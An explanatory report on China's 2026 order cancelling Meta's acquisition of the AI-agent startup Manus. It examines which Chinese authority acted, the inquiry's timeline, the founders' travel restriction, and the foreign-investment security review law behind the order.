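# China's order cancelling Meta's purchase of Manus: which authority acted and under what law

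## The purchase of Manus and the order that cancelled it

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for a user, such as coding an app or researching a market. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, began in Beijing in 2022 and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. At the end of 2025 the American company Meta bought the business for $2 billion or more, according to most press reports. On 27 April 2026 an office inside China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. In August 2026 Manus told its users that it was separating from Meta and would operate independently again.

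On paper, Meta's purchase of Manus was an American company buying a Singaporean one. The sale's connection to China lies in how the Singaporean company came to exist.

### From Beijing to Singapore

Xiao Hong, the chief executive of Manus, had already built a software business in Wuhan, Nightingale Technology, which made tools for the Chinese social media platform WeChat. In April 2022 he set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Its first product was Monica, a browser extension that let users put questions to several companies' language models in one place. Monica was aimed at customers outside China from the start, and by 2024 it had more than ten million users and was profitable, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

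Work on Manus itself began in October 2024, when most of the company's researchers and engineers were still in China. A Chinese disputes lawyer's chronology of the case, on the site of the legal directory Chambers, cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that engineers at the Beijing company developed the early version of Manus and that Xiao still held 28% of that company in early 2025.

The agent went live on 6 March 2025, by invitation only. Admirers called it a second "DeepSeek moment", after the Chinese laboratory whose models had startled the industry weeks before. But it ran mainly on Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, as the business magazine The Wire China (2026) pointed out. Manus therefore depended on Anthropic, which restricts sales to Chinese companies wherever they are located and so had reason to care whether Manus was Chinese.

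In April 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round, and one of its partners joined the company's board. The press reported a valuation of about $500 million, which the company never confirmed. Its earlier backers included the Chinese technology group Tencent and the investment firms ZhenFund and HSG.

The round caused trouble in Washington before any arose in Beijing. Since 2 January 2025, American rules had required US investors to notify the Treasury when they put money into artificial intelligence and other sensitive technologies in China. In May 2025 the news site Semafor reported that the Treasury was reviewing Benchmark's investment under those rules. According to people familiar with the inquiry, Benchmark's lawyers had concluded that the rules did not cover the investment because Manus trained no foundation model of its own (a large general-purpose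 model on which other products run) and Butterfly Effect was a Cayman Islands company. Senator John Cornyn still criticised the investment publicly, as Fortune (2025) noted when the Meta deal became public. The Wall Street Journal later reported that concern in Washington largely faded once Manus had moved its headquarters.

The move to Singapore came in mid-2025. *Beijing pulls a new lever* (2026), a weekly review by the consultancy Trivium China, dates it to June. Accounts differ on how many people went. The Chambers chronology repeats press reports that most of the China-based employees relocated. According to more detailed figures, the company had about 120 staff in China, moved around 40 core technical staff, or about a third, to Singapore and laid off the rest. Manus also shut its Chinese-language social media accounts, cut off users in mainland China and shelved a version for the Chinese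 market that it had planned with Alibaba's Qwen team. The Financial Times reported that its offices in China were empty by August.

Manus's reasons for leaving China are debatable. Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing who advises China's Ministry of Commerce, wrote in January 2026 that the gradual shedding of Chinese ties was "undoubtedly driven by U.S. regulations restricting investment in China". Xiao had given a commercial reason on a podcast, saying that users abroad might be willing to pay five times as much for software as users in China. The Wire China's article includes both explanations, which are compatible. But the Singapore company dates from 2023, well before the American investment rule took effect, so the rule can hardly be the only reason.

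By December 2025 Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and the San Francisco area, and its annual recurring revenue (current subscriptions extrapolated to a full year) had passed $100 million. On 29 December it announced that it was "joining Meta" and that it would stay in Singapore and keep selling subscriptions through its own app and website. The next day a Meta spokesperson said that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" after the transaction and that Manus would end its services and operations in China, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025).

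### The companies behind the name

"Manus" is the name of a product, and at least two companies, probably three, stand behind it. The evidence for them is uneven.

Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, a registered Chinese company, continued to exist after the business moved. In January 2026, after the sale to Meta, corporate data still showed Xiao as its legal representative and second-largest shareholder. Monica.cn, the Chinese version of the browser extension, was still running. A Meta spokesman told The Wire China that Monica.cn would wind down but gave no date.

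Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd. is a Singapore company dating from 2023, with a public registration number. Google's app store lists it as the developer of Manus, and the privacy policy has described Manus as the company's product since the launch.

The Singapore company's parent is reportedly a holding company in the Cayman Islands, though this layer is not documented like the other two. The Wire China names the parent as Butterfly Effect Holding and reports, from corporate records, that it owns the Singapore company outright. The lawyer writing for Chambers could not verify the name in public materials and declined to make a finding. A Cayman parent would be ordinary for a start-up with foreign investors, and it fits the argument that Benchmark's lawyers reportedly made about the Treasury rules.

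The Wire China could not establish which entity was the seller, or whether Meta acquired the Beijing company along with the rest. It raised the possibility that the deal was an "acquihire", in which the buyer pays for a team without taking a majority of the shares. Neowin's *Meta acquires Manus AI, plans to integrate agents while keeping service independent* (2025), published on the day of the announcement, reported a full acquisition, with the employees joining Meta. Meta and its lawyers have since called the deal an acquisition, which supports Neowin's account, but the Beijing company's part in it remains unclear.

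### What Meta paid, and whether the sale was complete

Manus's announcement of the purchase gave no price, Meta declined to disclose terms, and *Meta Platforms acquisition of Manus AI*, a notice from Meta's law firm Davis Polk, states only that the terms are undisclosed. The Wall Street Journal reported a price of more than $2 billion. Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025) reported the same figure, citing unnamed people who also said the two sides reached the agreement in about ten days.

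Later accounts give different figures. TechNode's *Manus related foreign investment deal ordered unwound in China* (2026) has "as much as $2 billion", which makes $2 billion the maximum instead of the minimum. The Chambers paper gives roughly $2.5 billion and cites the news site Axios, whose headline was that the deal "could be worth" that much. *Meta Moves to Buy Agent Tech*, a newsletter item, gives a range of $2 billion to $3 billion and credits the Wall Street Journal. The Axios wording is consistent with payments that depend on later events, which might explain part of the gap, but that is a guess. The safest wording is "more than $2 billion, according to press reports".

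The cash-flow statement in Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report filed three days after the order, does not list the purchase of Manus separately. It shows $372 million of cash spent on businesses and intangible assets between January and March 2026, and a further $2.17 billion of such purchases recorded as liabilities. The second figure is close to the reported price of Manus, but it covers acquisitions of every kind, so it does not show how much, if any, was for Manus.

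Published accounts contradict one another on whether the sale had gone through by April 2026. Some use wording that suggests it had not. *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026), the Associated Press report on the order, refers to a "planned acquisition". *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'* (Deng), a South China Morning Post article, refers to a "proposed buyout". *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), by a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, still used the term "proposed acquisition" in June. The newsletter item with the $2–3 billion range described the transaction as "pending government approval".

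Both companies acted as if the deal were complete. On 29 December 2025 Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that Manus "has joined Meta". The Manus website soon carried a banner announcing that it "is now part of Meta". Chan and colleagues took the banner as a sign that the deal was already complete, though they had called it planned a few paragraphs earlier. The law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) states that the transaction closed in December 2025 and that Meta had already integrated the operations. The Bloomberg columnist Ren (2026) likewise wrote in *Xi Is Right to Close the Pandora's Box Manus Opened* that the deal was sealed four months before the order and that Manus was by then inside some of Meta's tools.

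The evidence supports calling the purchase "completed", but the parties gave no closing date in either Manus's announcement or Davis Polk's notice. The Associated Press attributed the phrase "closed the deal" to the Wall Street Journal, but that can mean only that the two sides had agreed. The December 2025 date therefore rests on O'Melveny's statement and on how the companies acted. Completion matters because parties can obey a ban on a planned purchase by abandoning it, whereas Meta had to reverse a purchase after staff and systems had already been joined.

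### The order of 27 April 2026

The NDRC published the order on its website after an inquiry that the Ministry of Commerce had announced in January. The order is a single sentence of 54 Chinese characters, by Bloomberg's count. The Office of the Working Mechanism for the Security Review of Foreign Investment (the Security Review Office), which is housed in the NDRC, issued it.

The sentence prohibits the foreign acquisition of what it calls the Manus "project" and requires the parties to reverse the transaction. English versions agree on both points but differ in wording. *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, uses "revoke". Cheng (2026), in *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus project* for China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, uses "unwind". Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition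 of AI startup Manus* for the German broadcaster DW, quotes the statement as telling the parties to "withdraw the acquisition transaction". "Revoke" and "unwind" fit the facts better because the deal was already done, while "withdraw" suggests an offer. A reader who saw only the DW or Associated Press wording could easily conclude that the sale was still a plan, which may be part of the reason accounts of the case have called it "proposed" for so long.

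The order refers to a "project" and does not name Meta or any other party, as Chambers notes, though nobody doubts that the Security Review Office meant Meta. Reporters and commentators added Meta's name at once, so it appears in many sentences that look like quotations from the order but are not. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, paraphrases the decision in formal language as a ban on "Meta's acquisition of Manus". A day after the order, CGTN (2026), the same broadcaster's international channel, wrote of directives for Meta to withdraw its acquisition, although an earlier CGTN summary that was closer to the notice had left Meta out.

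The order cites no statute either. It states only that the office acted in accordance with laws and regulations. O'Melveny infers that the office used the security review rules, because it exists to run the security review of foreign investment. This is still an inference, though a strong one, and the Chambers paper reaches the same conclusion.

The NDRC gave no reasons when it announced the ban. O'Melveny opens by saying that the NDRC acted "on national security grounds", and much of the press used similar words. That ground follows from the kind of review the office conducts, but it doesn't show which danger the office had in mind. The office may have been concerned about losing engineers, code, data, or a promising company to an American rival.

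The published versions also contain no deadline for the reversal and no description of what it should involve. The order does not define the "project", so it is unclear which shares, software, staff and data had to go back, and to whom.

Meta responded the same day that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected the inquiry to end in a suitable way. This implied that the matter was still open, although the office had already decided it. Two days later, an analyst asked about the technology and the deal on Meta's quarterly earnings call. The chief financial officer, Susan Li, replied that Meta was "still working through the details" and had no update, according to Meta's (2026) transcript. A passage in the company's quarterly report of 30 April discusses regulators who challenge acquisitions after they close. The passage gives the example of Giphy, an image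 library that the British competition authority made Meta sell, but does not mention Manus.

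## Which Chinese agencies acted, and in what order

The Security Review Office made the decision on Manus, and the NDRC announced it. Reporters often treated the two as one body. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) attributes the order to the NDRC, while Xinhua distinguished between the two. Naming only the NDRC also leaves out the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which leads the review system with the NDRC and was the first agency to confirm that it was looking at the deal.

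### The Security Review Office

The office's full Chinese name is 外商投资安全审查工作机制办公室, which Yuyuan Tantian printed with the NDRC's name in brackets after it. The last part of the Chinese name means "office of the working mechanism". In Chinese government, a working mechanism is a standing arrangement through which several ministries share a task. It has no minister, and its members keep their own powers and staff. One of them usually hosts an office that does the routine work.

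The NDRC hosts the office for the security review of foreign investment. Zhou explains that this office runs the system from day to day, while the NDRC and MOFCOM jointly lead the mechanism. Besides its planning work, the NDRC shapes industrial policy and oversees strategic investment. MOFCOM regulates foreign investment and trade. A foreign purchase of a Chinese AI business falls within both remits, which is presumably why the two share leadership.

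The mechanism's other members are harder to establish. Zhou names none, and neither does the lawyer writing for Chambers. When MOFCOM spoke about the inquiry, it mentioned only "relevant departments". Zhou compares the Chinese system with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which does similar work reviewing foreign purchases of American businesses, but American law names the departments that sit on CFIUS. No comparable list is available for the Manus case, and the order describes no procedure, so outsiders can't tell which ministries took part in the decision, whether any of them objected, or whether the NDRC and MOFCOM agreed from the start.

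### The inquiry from January to April 2026

Chinese agencies made two steps of the inquiry public. MOFCOM announced an assessment of the purchase on 8 January 2026, and the Security Review Office prohibited the purchase on 27 April, according to *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of government measures. Almost everything else known about the inquiry comes from unnamed people who spoke to newspapers.

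The earliest reported step came from China's National Security Commission, which President Xi Jinping leads. According to the Financial Times, the commission assessed the sale shortly after its announcement in December 2025 and called it a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out the country's technology base. OODA Loop's *Inside China’s probe of Meta’s ‘conspiratorial’ $2bn Manus deal*, a summary of the article, attributes this to two people who learned of the outcome later, and adds that senior Communist Party leaders usually read the commission's reports directly. The Decoder's *Beijing brands Meta's Manus acquisition as "conspiratorial"* says the assessment triggered the review by several agencies.

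If the two people were right, the regulators already had a hostile verdict from the top of the party when they started work, and part of their job was to find a law that fitted it. Their account calls for caution because neither is reported to have taken part in the assessment, and the article came out only after the NDRC had summoned the founders in March, when it was easy to see the whole affair as settled from the beginning. The account also fits poorly with Bloomberg's reporting in January that the review could still end without penalties and that, according to people familiar with the matter, some officials had privately expressed support for Manus. The Financial Times article itself mentioned officials who feared that harsh measures would frighten the technology sector.

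MOFCOM's role became public in early January, when the Financial Times, citing two people, reported that ministry officials were examining whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore and then sell to Meta. Reuters repeated the report but could not verify it. The review was preliminary and might not lead to a formal investigation. If Manus had needed a licence, Beijing would have leverage over the deal and, in an extreme case, could try to make the parties abandon it.

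On 8 January the ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, confirmed that it was looking at the purchase, in reply to a South China Morning Post reporter at a regular briefing. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* translates the whole reply. He Yadong said companies must follow Chinese law in outbound investment, technology exports, cross-border data transfers, and cross-border mergers and acquisitions. He then gave a shorter list of what the ministry would assess with the other departments: export controls, technology import and export, and outbound investment.

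Chambers combines the two lists and presents all five fields as directions for the assessment. That slightly overstates the assessment's scope if Geopolitechs' translation is right, because He mentioned data transfers and mergers only as part of companies' general duties. A more serious discrepancy concerns the last item of the assessment. *China to Look Into Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus, Ministry Says* (Liao, 2026) gives it as "foreign investment", which would mean that MOFCOM had pointed in January to the field of law that ended the deal. Geopolitechs and Chambers both give it as "outbound investment", meaning Chinese money going abroad, which falls under different rules. Their version is more likely to be correct, so it seems that He said nothing in January about a security review of foreign investment.

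The English versions also differ on whether MOFCOM announced an "assessment" or an "investigation". Digital Policy Alert's *China Ministry of Commerce announced assessment of Meta Platforms acquisition of Manus* uses "assessment" in its title, but the title of the government page it cites has "investigation". "Assessment" is safer because the Financial Times was still reporting in late March that no formal investigation had begun.

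The first public mention of national security came the same day, from unnamed people. Bloomberg Law's *China Reviews Meta’s $2 Billion Deal to Buy AI Startup Manus* (2026) reported that regulators had already begun a review that covered possible national security implications. The article also included He's on-the-record remarks, so a quick reader could easily take both for the ministry's position.

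On 23 January, Bloomberg Law's *China Deepens Review of Meta’s Landmark $2 Billion Manus Buyout* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that regulators were now also looking at cross-border currency flows, tax accounting and overseas investments. He had already listed outbound investment on 8 January, so only currency and tax were new. Chambers ranks these two lowest among the legal grounds discussed in the case because no Chinese authority has confirmed them. In Bloomberg's account, the central issue was still whether an American company had obtained Chinese technology or user data.

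The outcome was still uncertain when PYMNTS published *China Expands Review of Meta's $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (2026), a longer summary of the same reporting. People familiar with the matter said that Manus's backers had already received their money, which would make a reversal difficult in practice. The summary also dates official interest in Manus to the summer of 2025. When the company began moving staff from Beijing and Wuhan to Singapore, regulators privately raised concerns about taxes and cross-border data handling, but they opened no formal inquiry because they believed the company would keep strong links to China. The sale to Meta removed the basis for that belief because it included a promise to end Chinese ownership and operations.

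In March the NDRC became the most visible agency in the case. The New York Times reported on 17 March that NDRC officials had called in executives of both Meta and Manus late the previous week to express concerns about the deal, according to a summary in TBPN Digest (2026). On 25 March the Financial Times, citing three people, reported that Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist of Manus, had been called to a meeting at the NDRC in Beijing that month. Officials there questioned them about possible violations of the rules on foreign direct investment, as relayed in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The two newspapers may have been describing the same meeting, though Meta's executives appear only in the first account.

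In January, the reports named MOFCOM, and the main issue was exports. By March, they named the NDRC, which was asking about foreign investment, the field of the order that followed.

One explanation is that officials tried the export rules first, found them a poor fit and changed course. Another is that the two ministries had worked together all along through the mechanism they jointly lead, with MOFCOM speaking in public because it holds regular press briefings. No published evidence establishes which is correct. Outsiders did not expect the change. In January, Geopolitechs expected MOFCOM to lead the investigation and thought China might choose not to penalise Manus. After the order, Trivium China, which had expected some intervention since January, described the security review as a weapon that Beijing had never publicly used before.

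On 24 April, Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) reported, again citing unnamed people, that the NDRC and other agencies had also told several private technology firms to refuse American capital unless they had explicit approval. The order on Manus followed three days later, and there is an official source for both the decision and the body that made it.

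The order cannot have been a complete surprise, though Bloomberg called it a surprise. Bloomberg itself had raised the risk of an unwinding in January, and the Financial Times had since reported that some Chinese investors were discussing how to reverse the deal. Chambers infers that a prohibition usually follows failed talks, because the review rules let officials question the parties and allow the parties to change their plans or offer conditions. The March meetings would fit that pattern, but accounts of them mention only concerns and questions, and the order does not disclose whether Meta or Manus ever proposed terms.

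### Whether the founders could leave China

In the same report of 25 March, the Financial Times said that China had barred Xiao and Ji from leaving the country. Both men worked in Singapore and had come to Beijing because the NDRC summoned them, so the restriction kept them from their headquarters. Nobody had been charged. According to Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures 'Second DeepSeek' Manus After Meta Acquisition*, three sources described the summons, but only two of them described the travel restriction, which was to last while the regulatory review was under way.

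Kaur (2026) added in *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*, citing the same report, that the two co-founders could travel freely inside China and that Manus was looking for legal and consulting help. China's Ministry of Public Security did not immediately answer questions from Reuters.

The Wall Street Journal published a milder version on 26 March, though its headline was "Manus's Leaders Can't Leave China". According to Chambers, the article said officials had interviewed the two executives and advised them not to leave for the time being, as guidance rather than a formal exit ban.

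Officials who spoke on the record neither confirmed nor denied the story. Caixin's *Meta’s Manus Deal Faces Scrutiny in China Over Tech Exports, Antitrust Concerns* (2026) reports that on 26 March a foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said he was not familiar with the matter and referred reporters to the relevant authorities. On 2 April MOFCOM said it was not aware of the situation, which is a little odd because it leads the review mechanism jointly with the NDRC. It may have given a stock reply, or the NDRC may have dealt with the founders on its own.

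Both newspapers report that Chinese officials told Xiao and Ji to stay in China, but they differ on the legal form of the instruction, so it is unclear whether officials issued a formal ban. Border police can enforce a formal ban at the airport, while advice works only if the listener fears the consequences of ignoring it. For two executives whose company was under review, the practical difference was probably small. A formal ban would not have been unusual, since Beijing routinely stops people from leaving when they may face investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

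The Security Review Office reached its decision on 27 April. The travel ban on Manus's founders, for which the review was supposed to be the reason, was still in place in mid-August, when the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift it. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), a Portuguese account of that report, adds that Xiao had told employees he intended to return to Singapore soon. The plan for undoing the sale still needed final approval from regulators led by the NDRC.

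*中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞, reports an assurance from regulators that Manus could operate without interference once it had separated from Meta. The timing of the reported plan to lift the founders' travel ban suggests that officials kept them in China until the reversal was nearly complete, but this is an inference, and the reports do not attribute that motive to anyone.

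On 8 October, Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that Xiao and Ji were no longer barred from leaving China. Xiao had recently travelled between China and Singapore, and he was in Singapore on 28 September when Manus released the second version of its agent. His restriction therefore ended between mid-August and 28 September. The article does not include a comparable date for Ji.

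The headline in Lianhe Zaobao, a Singapore daily, uses the term *biankong* (边控), literally "border control", which normally means that border officers have orders to stop someone. That suggests a formal ban, but a newspaper's choice of word is weak evidence when nobody has published a document. The article cites no official announcement that the restriction had ended.

### The internet regulator and the competition authority

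The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, did not issue the order, though it is sometimes credited with blocking the sale. Official media and the major news agencies all attributed the decision to the NDRC or to the office inside it, and Cheng, in China Daily, attributed the announcement to the office as well.

The argument that the CAC played a smaller part starts from how Chinese regulators divide their work. According to Geopolitechs, the NDRC leads the review of outbound investment, MOFCOM administers technology exports, and the CAC oversees the security assessments that companies may need before they send data abroad. Cross-border mergers can involve three agencies: the NDRC, MOFCOM and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces competition law. Geopolitechs concluded from He Yadong's reference to "relevant departments"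 that the NDRC and the CAC would both probably join the inquiry.

That prediction, made on the day of the statement, proved right about the NDRC, but no later report confirms it for the CAC. Bloomberg's January account made user data one of the central questions, but neither its opening nor the PYMNTS summary names the CAC. The regulators who reportedly worried about Manus's data in the summer of 2025 are also unidentified, though they may well have included people from the CAC, since it regulates the internet. The Financial Times's later list of agencies drawn into the review includes the NDRC, MOFCOM and the competition authority, but not the CAC.

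People probably name the CAC by mistake as the agency that blocked the purchase because it polices data leaving China and officials were said to fear for Chinese users' data. Another body made the decision. The CAC could have contributed as one of MOFCOM's "relevant departments", or even as part of the review mechanism, whose membership is unknown, but any claim that it helped to investigate is an inference from its usual duties.

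The evidence that SAMR took part in the inquiry is stronger. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the review involved China's antitrust watchdog, which is SAMR, and The Decoder's summary of that report lists competition law among the tools that agencies were using. Caixin also reported at the end of March that the deal faced antitrust scrutiny in China. This evidence is still anonymously sourced or general, and it does not show what SAMR examined or whether it ever asked Meta to submit the purchase for a merger review.

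Nor did SAMR's reported interest lead to any known ruling, and Trivium China counts antitrust rules among the tools that the NDRC passed over.

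## How China's foreign investment security review works

The Security Review Office takes its powers from the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment (the Security Review Measures), a ministerial order of 23 articles in force since 18 January 2021. Under the Measures, the office can review a foreign investment in advance, prohibit it, and make the parties reverse it if they have already gone ahead. The order on Manus cites none of the articles, so readers must infer from the text how the office applied them.

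### The statutes behind the Measures

The broadest authority is article 59 of the National Security Law, *中华人民共和国国家安全法*, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed in July 2015. It provides for security reviews of foreign investment that affects or may affect national security. It also covers key technologies, network products and services, construction projects, and "other major matters and activities". Article 60 assigns the decisions and their enforcement to central government departments.

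The same law may explain the reported role of the National Security Commission, which the Measures do not mention. Article 5 puts a central leadership body in charge of making national security decisions and coordinating major security matters. If the commission assessed the Manus sale in December 2025, as the Financial Times reported, it was probably acting as that body.

The Foreign Investment Law, *中华人民共和国外商投资法* (2019), took effect on 1 January 2020. Its article 35 establishes a security review for foreign investment and makes any decision lawfully reached in such a review final. The article does not name a reviewing body, set a deadline or list any sectors.

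The Measures, *外商投资安全审查办法* (2020), supply those details and cite both statutes as their basis. According to the NDRC's order of promulgation (2020), the NDRC adopted them on 27 November 2020 and the State Council, China's cabinet, approved them. The heads of the NDRC and MOFCOM issued them on 19 December as Order No. 37.

Before the Measures, China reviewed foreign investment for security risks under two narrower sets of rules, which the Beijing lawyer Li Xiaohao (李晓皓) describes in *我国正式建立外商投资国家安全审查制度*. The 2011 rules applied only to mergers and acquisitions, and the 2015 rules applied to every form of investment but only inside free-trade zones. The Measures cover every form of investment across the country. Li also points out that the American committee, CFIUS, can only review a purchase and recommend that the president stop it. The Security Review Office can prohibit a purchase itself.

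### Which investments the parties must file

Article 2 of the Measures defines foreign investment as investment that foreigners make "directly or indirectly" within China. This includes starting a new project or company, buying the shares or assets of a Chinese company, and investing in some other way. The hardest legal question in the case is whether buying a company in Singapore can meet that definition, and the Measures contain no explicit answer.

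Article 4 requires a filing before a foreign investment goes ahead, but only in certain fields. In the defence industry, the industries that support it, and areas around military sites, a filing is required whatever the size of the stake. In civilian fields, it is required only if the foreign investor would gain actual control of the company. The civilian fields are farm products, energy, natural resources, heavy equipment, infrastructure, transport, culture, finance, "important information technology and internet products and services", "key technologies" and any other important field.

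All of these must also bear on national security. The Measures do not define "important" or "key", and the last entry could cover almost anything. The list does not name artificial intelligence, but a product like Manus could fall under information technology or key technologies. The law firm Morgan Lewis argues in *The Manus Decision* (2026) that this breadth made the security review attractive to regulators because they did not have to identify a specific controlled technology.

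Actual control takes three forms in the Chinese text:

- The foreign investor holds 50% or more of the shares.
- The investor holds less than 50%, but its votes can materially influence the decisions of the board or the shareholders.
- The investor can materially influence the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology in some other way.

In the Chinese text, the first form of control includes a share of exactly 50%, though Zhou gives the threshold as "more than 50 per cent". The second form starts below 50%, which confirms that the first includes it. A half share in a joint venture therefore counts as control without any further test.

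The third form of control is the vaguest. Zhou translates the Chinese term for the influence it requires, 重大影响, as "material influence", while Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), a law firm's guide, translates it as "significant impact". Neither translation makes clear how much influence is enough. Morgan Lewis warns that the review may reach minority investors, and describes this as jurisdiction without a change of control. That description is not strictly accurate, because the Measures treat material influence as a kind of control, but the warning is still valid. A venture capital firm with a small stake and a board seat could not safely assume it was exempt.

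The third form also makes it less important whether Meta's purchase was an "acquihire", as The Wire China had speculated, because a buyer that takes over a company's engineers and technology can have actual control even if it holds few shares.

Filing is compulsory for a deal within article 4, and the duty falls on the foreign investor or the relevant parties in China. English-language accounts can mislead on both points. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merger Control 2026*, place the duty on the foreign investor. Morgan Lewis writes that the Measures "allow for voluntary filing" of deals that clearly fall within their scope, but under the Chinese text the parties must file on their own initiative, without waiting for a request.

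### From filing to decision

Parties may consult the office before they file (article 5). The filing must include a form describing the investor and the investment, the investment plan, a statement on whether the investment affects national security, and any other material the office requires (article 6). The office's time limit starts when it receives a filing that meets these requirements.

| Stage | Time limit | Possible results |
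|---|---|---|
| Preliminary review (article 7) | 15 working days | No security review needed, or a general review |
| General review (article 8) | 30 working days | Clearance, or a special review |
| Special review (article 9) | 60 working days, with possible extension | Clearance, clearance with conditions, or prohibition |

The parties may not carry out the investment during any of these stages. The office can prohibit a filed deal only after the deal has gone through all three stages, at the end of the special review. The time limits are maximums, so the office can complete the stages as quickly as it chooses.

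In special circumstances, the office may extend the special review if it notifies the parties in writing. The Chinese text sets no limit on the extension, so the review has no fixed maximum length. Morgan Lewis puts the longest possible review at about 150 working days, but this assumes one extension of 60 days and excludes the preliminary review.

The time the parties take to supply further documents that the office has requested does not count toward the review period (article 10). If they amend their investment plan, the period restarts from the day the office receives the new version, and if they withdraw the investment, the review ends (article 11).

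The office can clear an investment with conditions if the conditions would remove the effect on national security and the parties accept them in writing. It must list the conditions in its decision, and it can later demand evidence or inspect sites to check compliance (article 13). If the parties change their plan after clearance in a way that may affect national security, they must file again (article 14).

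If the office prohibits a deal after the parties have invested, article 12 requires them to dispose of the shares or assets within a set period, take any other necessary measures, restore the situation that existed before the investment, and remove the effect on national security. These duties match the Manus order well, except that the published order sets no deadline. The office must also notify the parties of its decision in writing, so Meta and Manus may have received a longer, unpublished document that included one.

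### Deals that nobody files

Companies cannot avoid a review by not filing. Article 4 lets the office demand a filing for any investment in the listed fields, and article 15 lets government bodies, companies, associations and members of the public suggest a review. The Measures set no time limit on opening a review of a completed deal. The United States can also review completed deals. Chambers gives the example of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, which bought the American app Musical.ly in 2017. In August 2020, after a retroactive review by CFIUS, the United States ordered ByteDance to divest TikTok's American business.

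If parties go ahead without a required filing, the office first orders them to file by a deadline. It orders them to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation only if they refuse (article 16). The office can order the same reversal if parties obtained clearance with false documents (article 17), or if they break the conditions of a clearance and refuse to correct this (article 18). In all these cases, the breach also goes on the parties' record in the national credit information system, which can bring penalties from other agencies (article 19).

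The Measures contain no fines, though the Foreign Investment Law sets fines of up to 500,000 yuan for companies that persistently fail to report basic information about an investment. The main threat to a company of Meta's size is having to reverse the investment.

There is no public record of a filing by Meta or Manus, and the speed of the deal makes a filing before completion unlikely. The two sides reportedly reached agreement in about ten days, and the deal closed in the month it was announced, according to O'Melveny. The preliminary review alone can take three weeks. Meta may well have concluded that it did not need to file in Beijing because it was buying a Singaporean company.

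The order itself suggests that the parties filed at some later stage, perhaps because the office demanded it. It both prohibits the investment and requires its reversal. Articles 9 and 12, which provide for these two steps, refer throughout to investments that the parties have filed. Article 16, on parties who refuse to file, provides for a reversal but does not mention a prohibition. Chambers also links the order to articles 9 and 12 but does not discuss whether anyone filed.

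This interpretation relies on the wording, and the office may not have been so careful. It may have prohibited a deal that nobody had filed for review because it thought its general duty to protect national security gave it enough authority.

### The timetable applied to Manus

The time limits for the three stages add up to 105 working days. MOFCOM announced its assessment of the purchase on 8 January 2026, and the Security Review Office issued the order 77 weekdays later, on 27 April. The period had fewer than 77 working days because it included the Lunar New Year and Qingming holidays.

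If the review period began on 8 January and weekday holidays are counted as working days, the preliminary review would have had to end by 29 January, the general review by 12 March and the special review by 4 June. The office would have issued its order 32 weekdays into a special review that could last 60, and would have needed no extension.

On these assumptions, the special review would have begun around the time that, according to the New York Times, NDRC officials called in executives of both companies. The match is suggestive, but it depends on an unconfirmed starting date. MOFCOM's statement on 8 January did not announce a security review. The legal review period starts with a complete filing, and no date for one is public.

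The review could also have started later. If the office received a filing only after the meetings in mid-March, it still had about 30 weekdays before 27 April. That would have been enough for all three stages, since none has a minimum length.

Manus announced the purchase on 29 December 2025, 85 weekdays before the order. Unless the parties had filed before the announcement, the office must have decided in less than the 105 working days available to it. Any time the parties spent supplying documents would not count towards that limit. The dates do not suggest that the office missed a deadline, but they also do not show whether it went through the stages in order.

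### No appeal, and the chances to negotiate beforehand

Under Article 26 of the Foreign Investment Law, a foreign investor that objects to an official decision can normally complain through a special mechanism for foreign-invested companies, apply for administrative reconsideration (in which a government body re-examines the decision), or sue. Article 35 makes an exception for security reviews, whose decisions are final.

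Article 35 does not specify what "final" excludes. Chambers reads it as ruling out both reconsideration and a lawsuit, which is the natural reading because the sentence would otherwise add little. Since the article applies to decisions made "in accordance with law", a party might argue that a decision was unlawful, but neither the law nor the Measures name a body that would hear the argument, so Meta had no obvious place to take it. Anyone who wanted to test whether the office may prohibit a deal without a filing would face the same obstacle.

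Chambers contrasts the Manus case with TikTok's treatment in the United States. Congress published a committee report explaining the 2024 law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or leave the American market. ByteDance challenged the law up to the Supreme Court, which ruled against it in January 2025 in a detailed judgment setting out the security risks. In the Manus case, only a single sentence has been made public, and the Measures do not require the office to publish its reasons.

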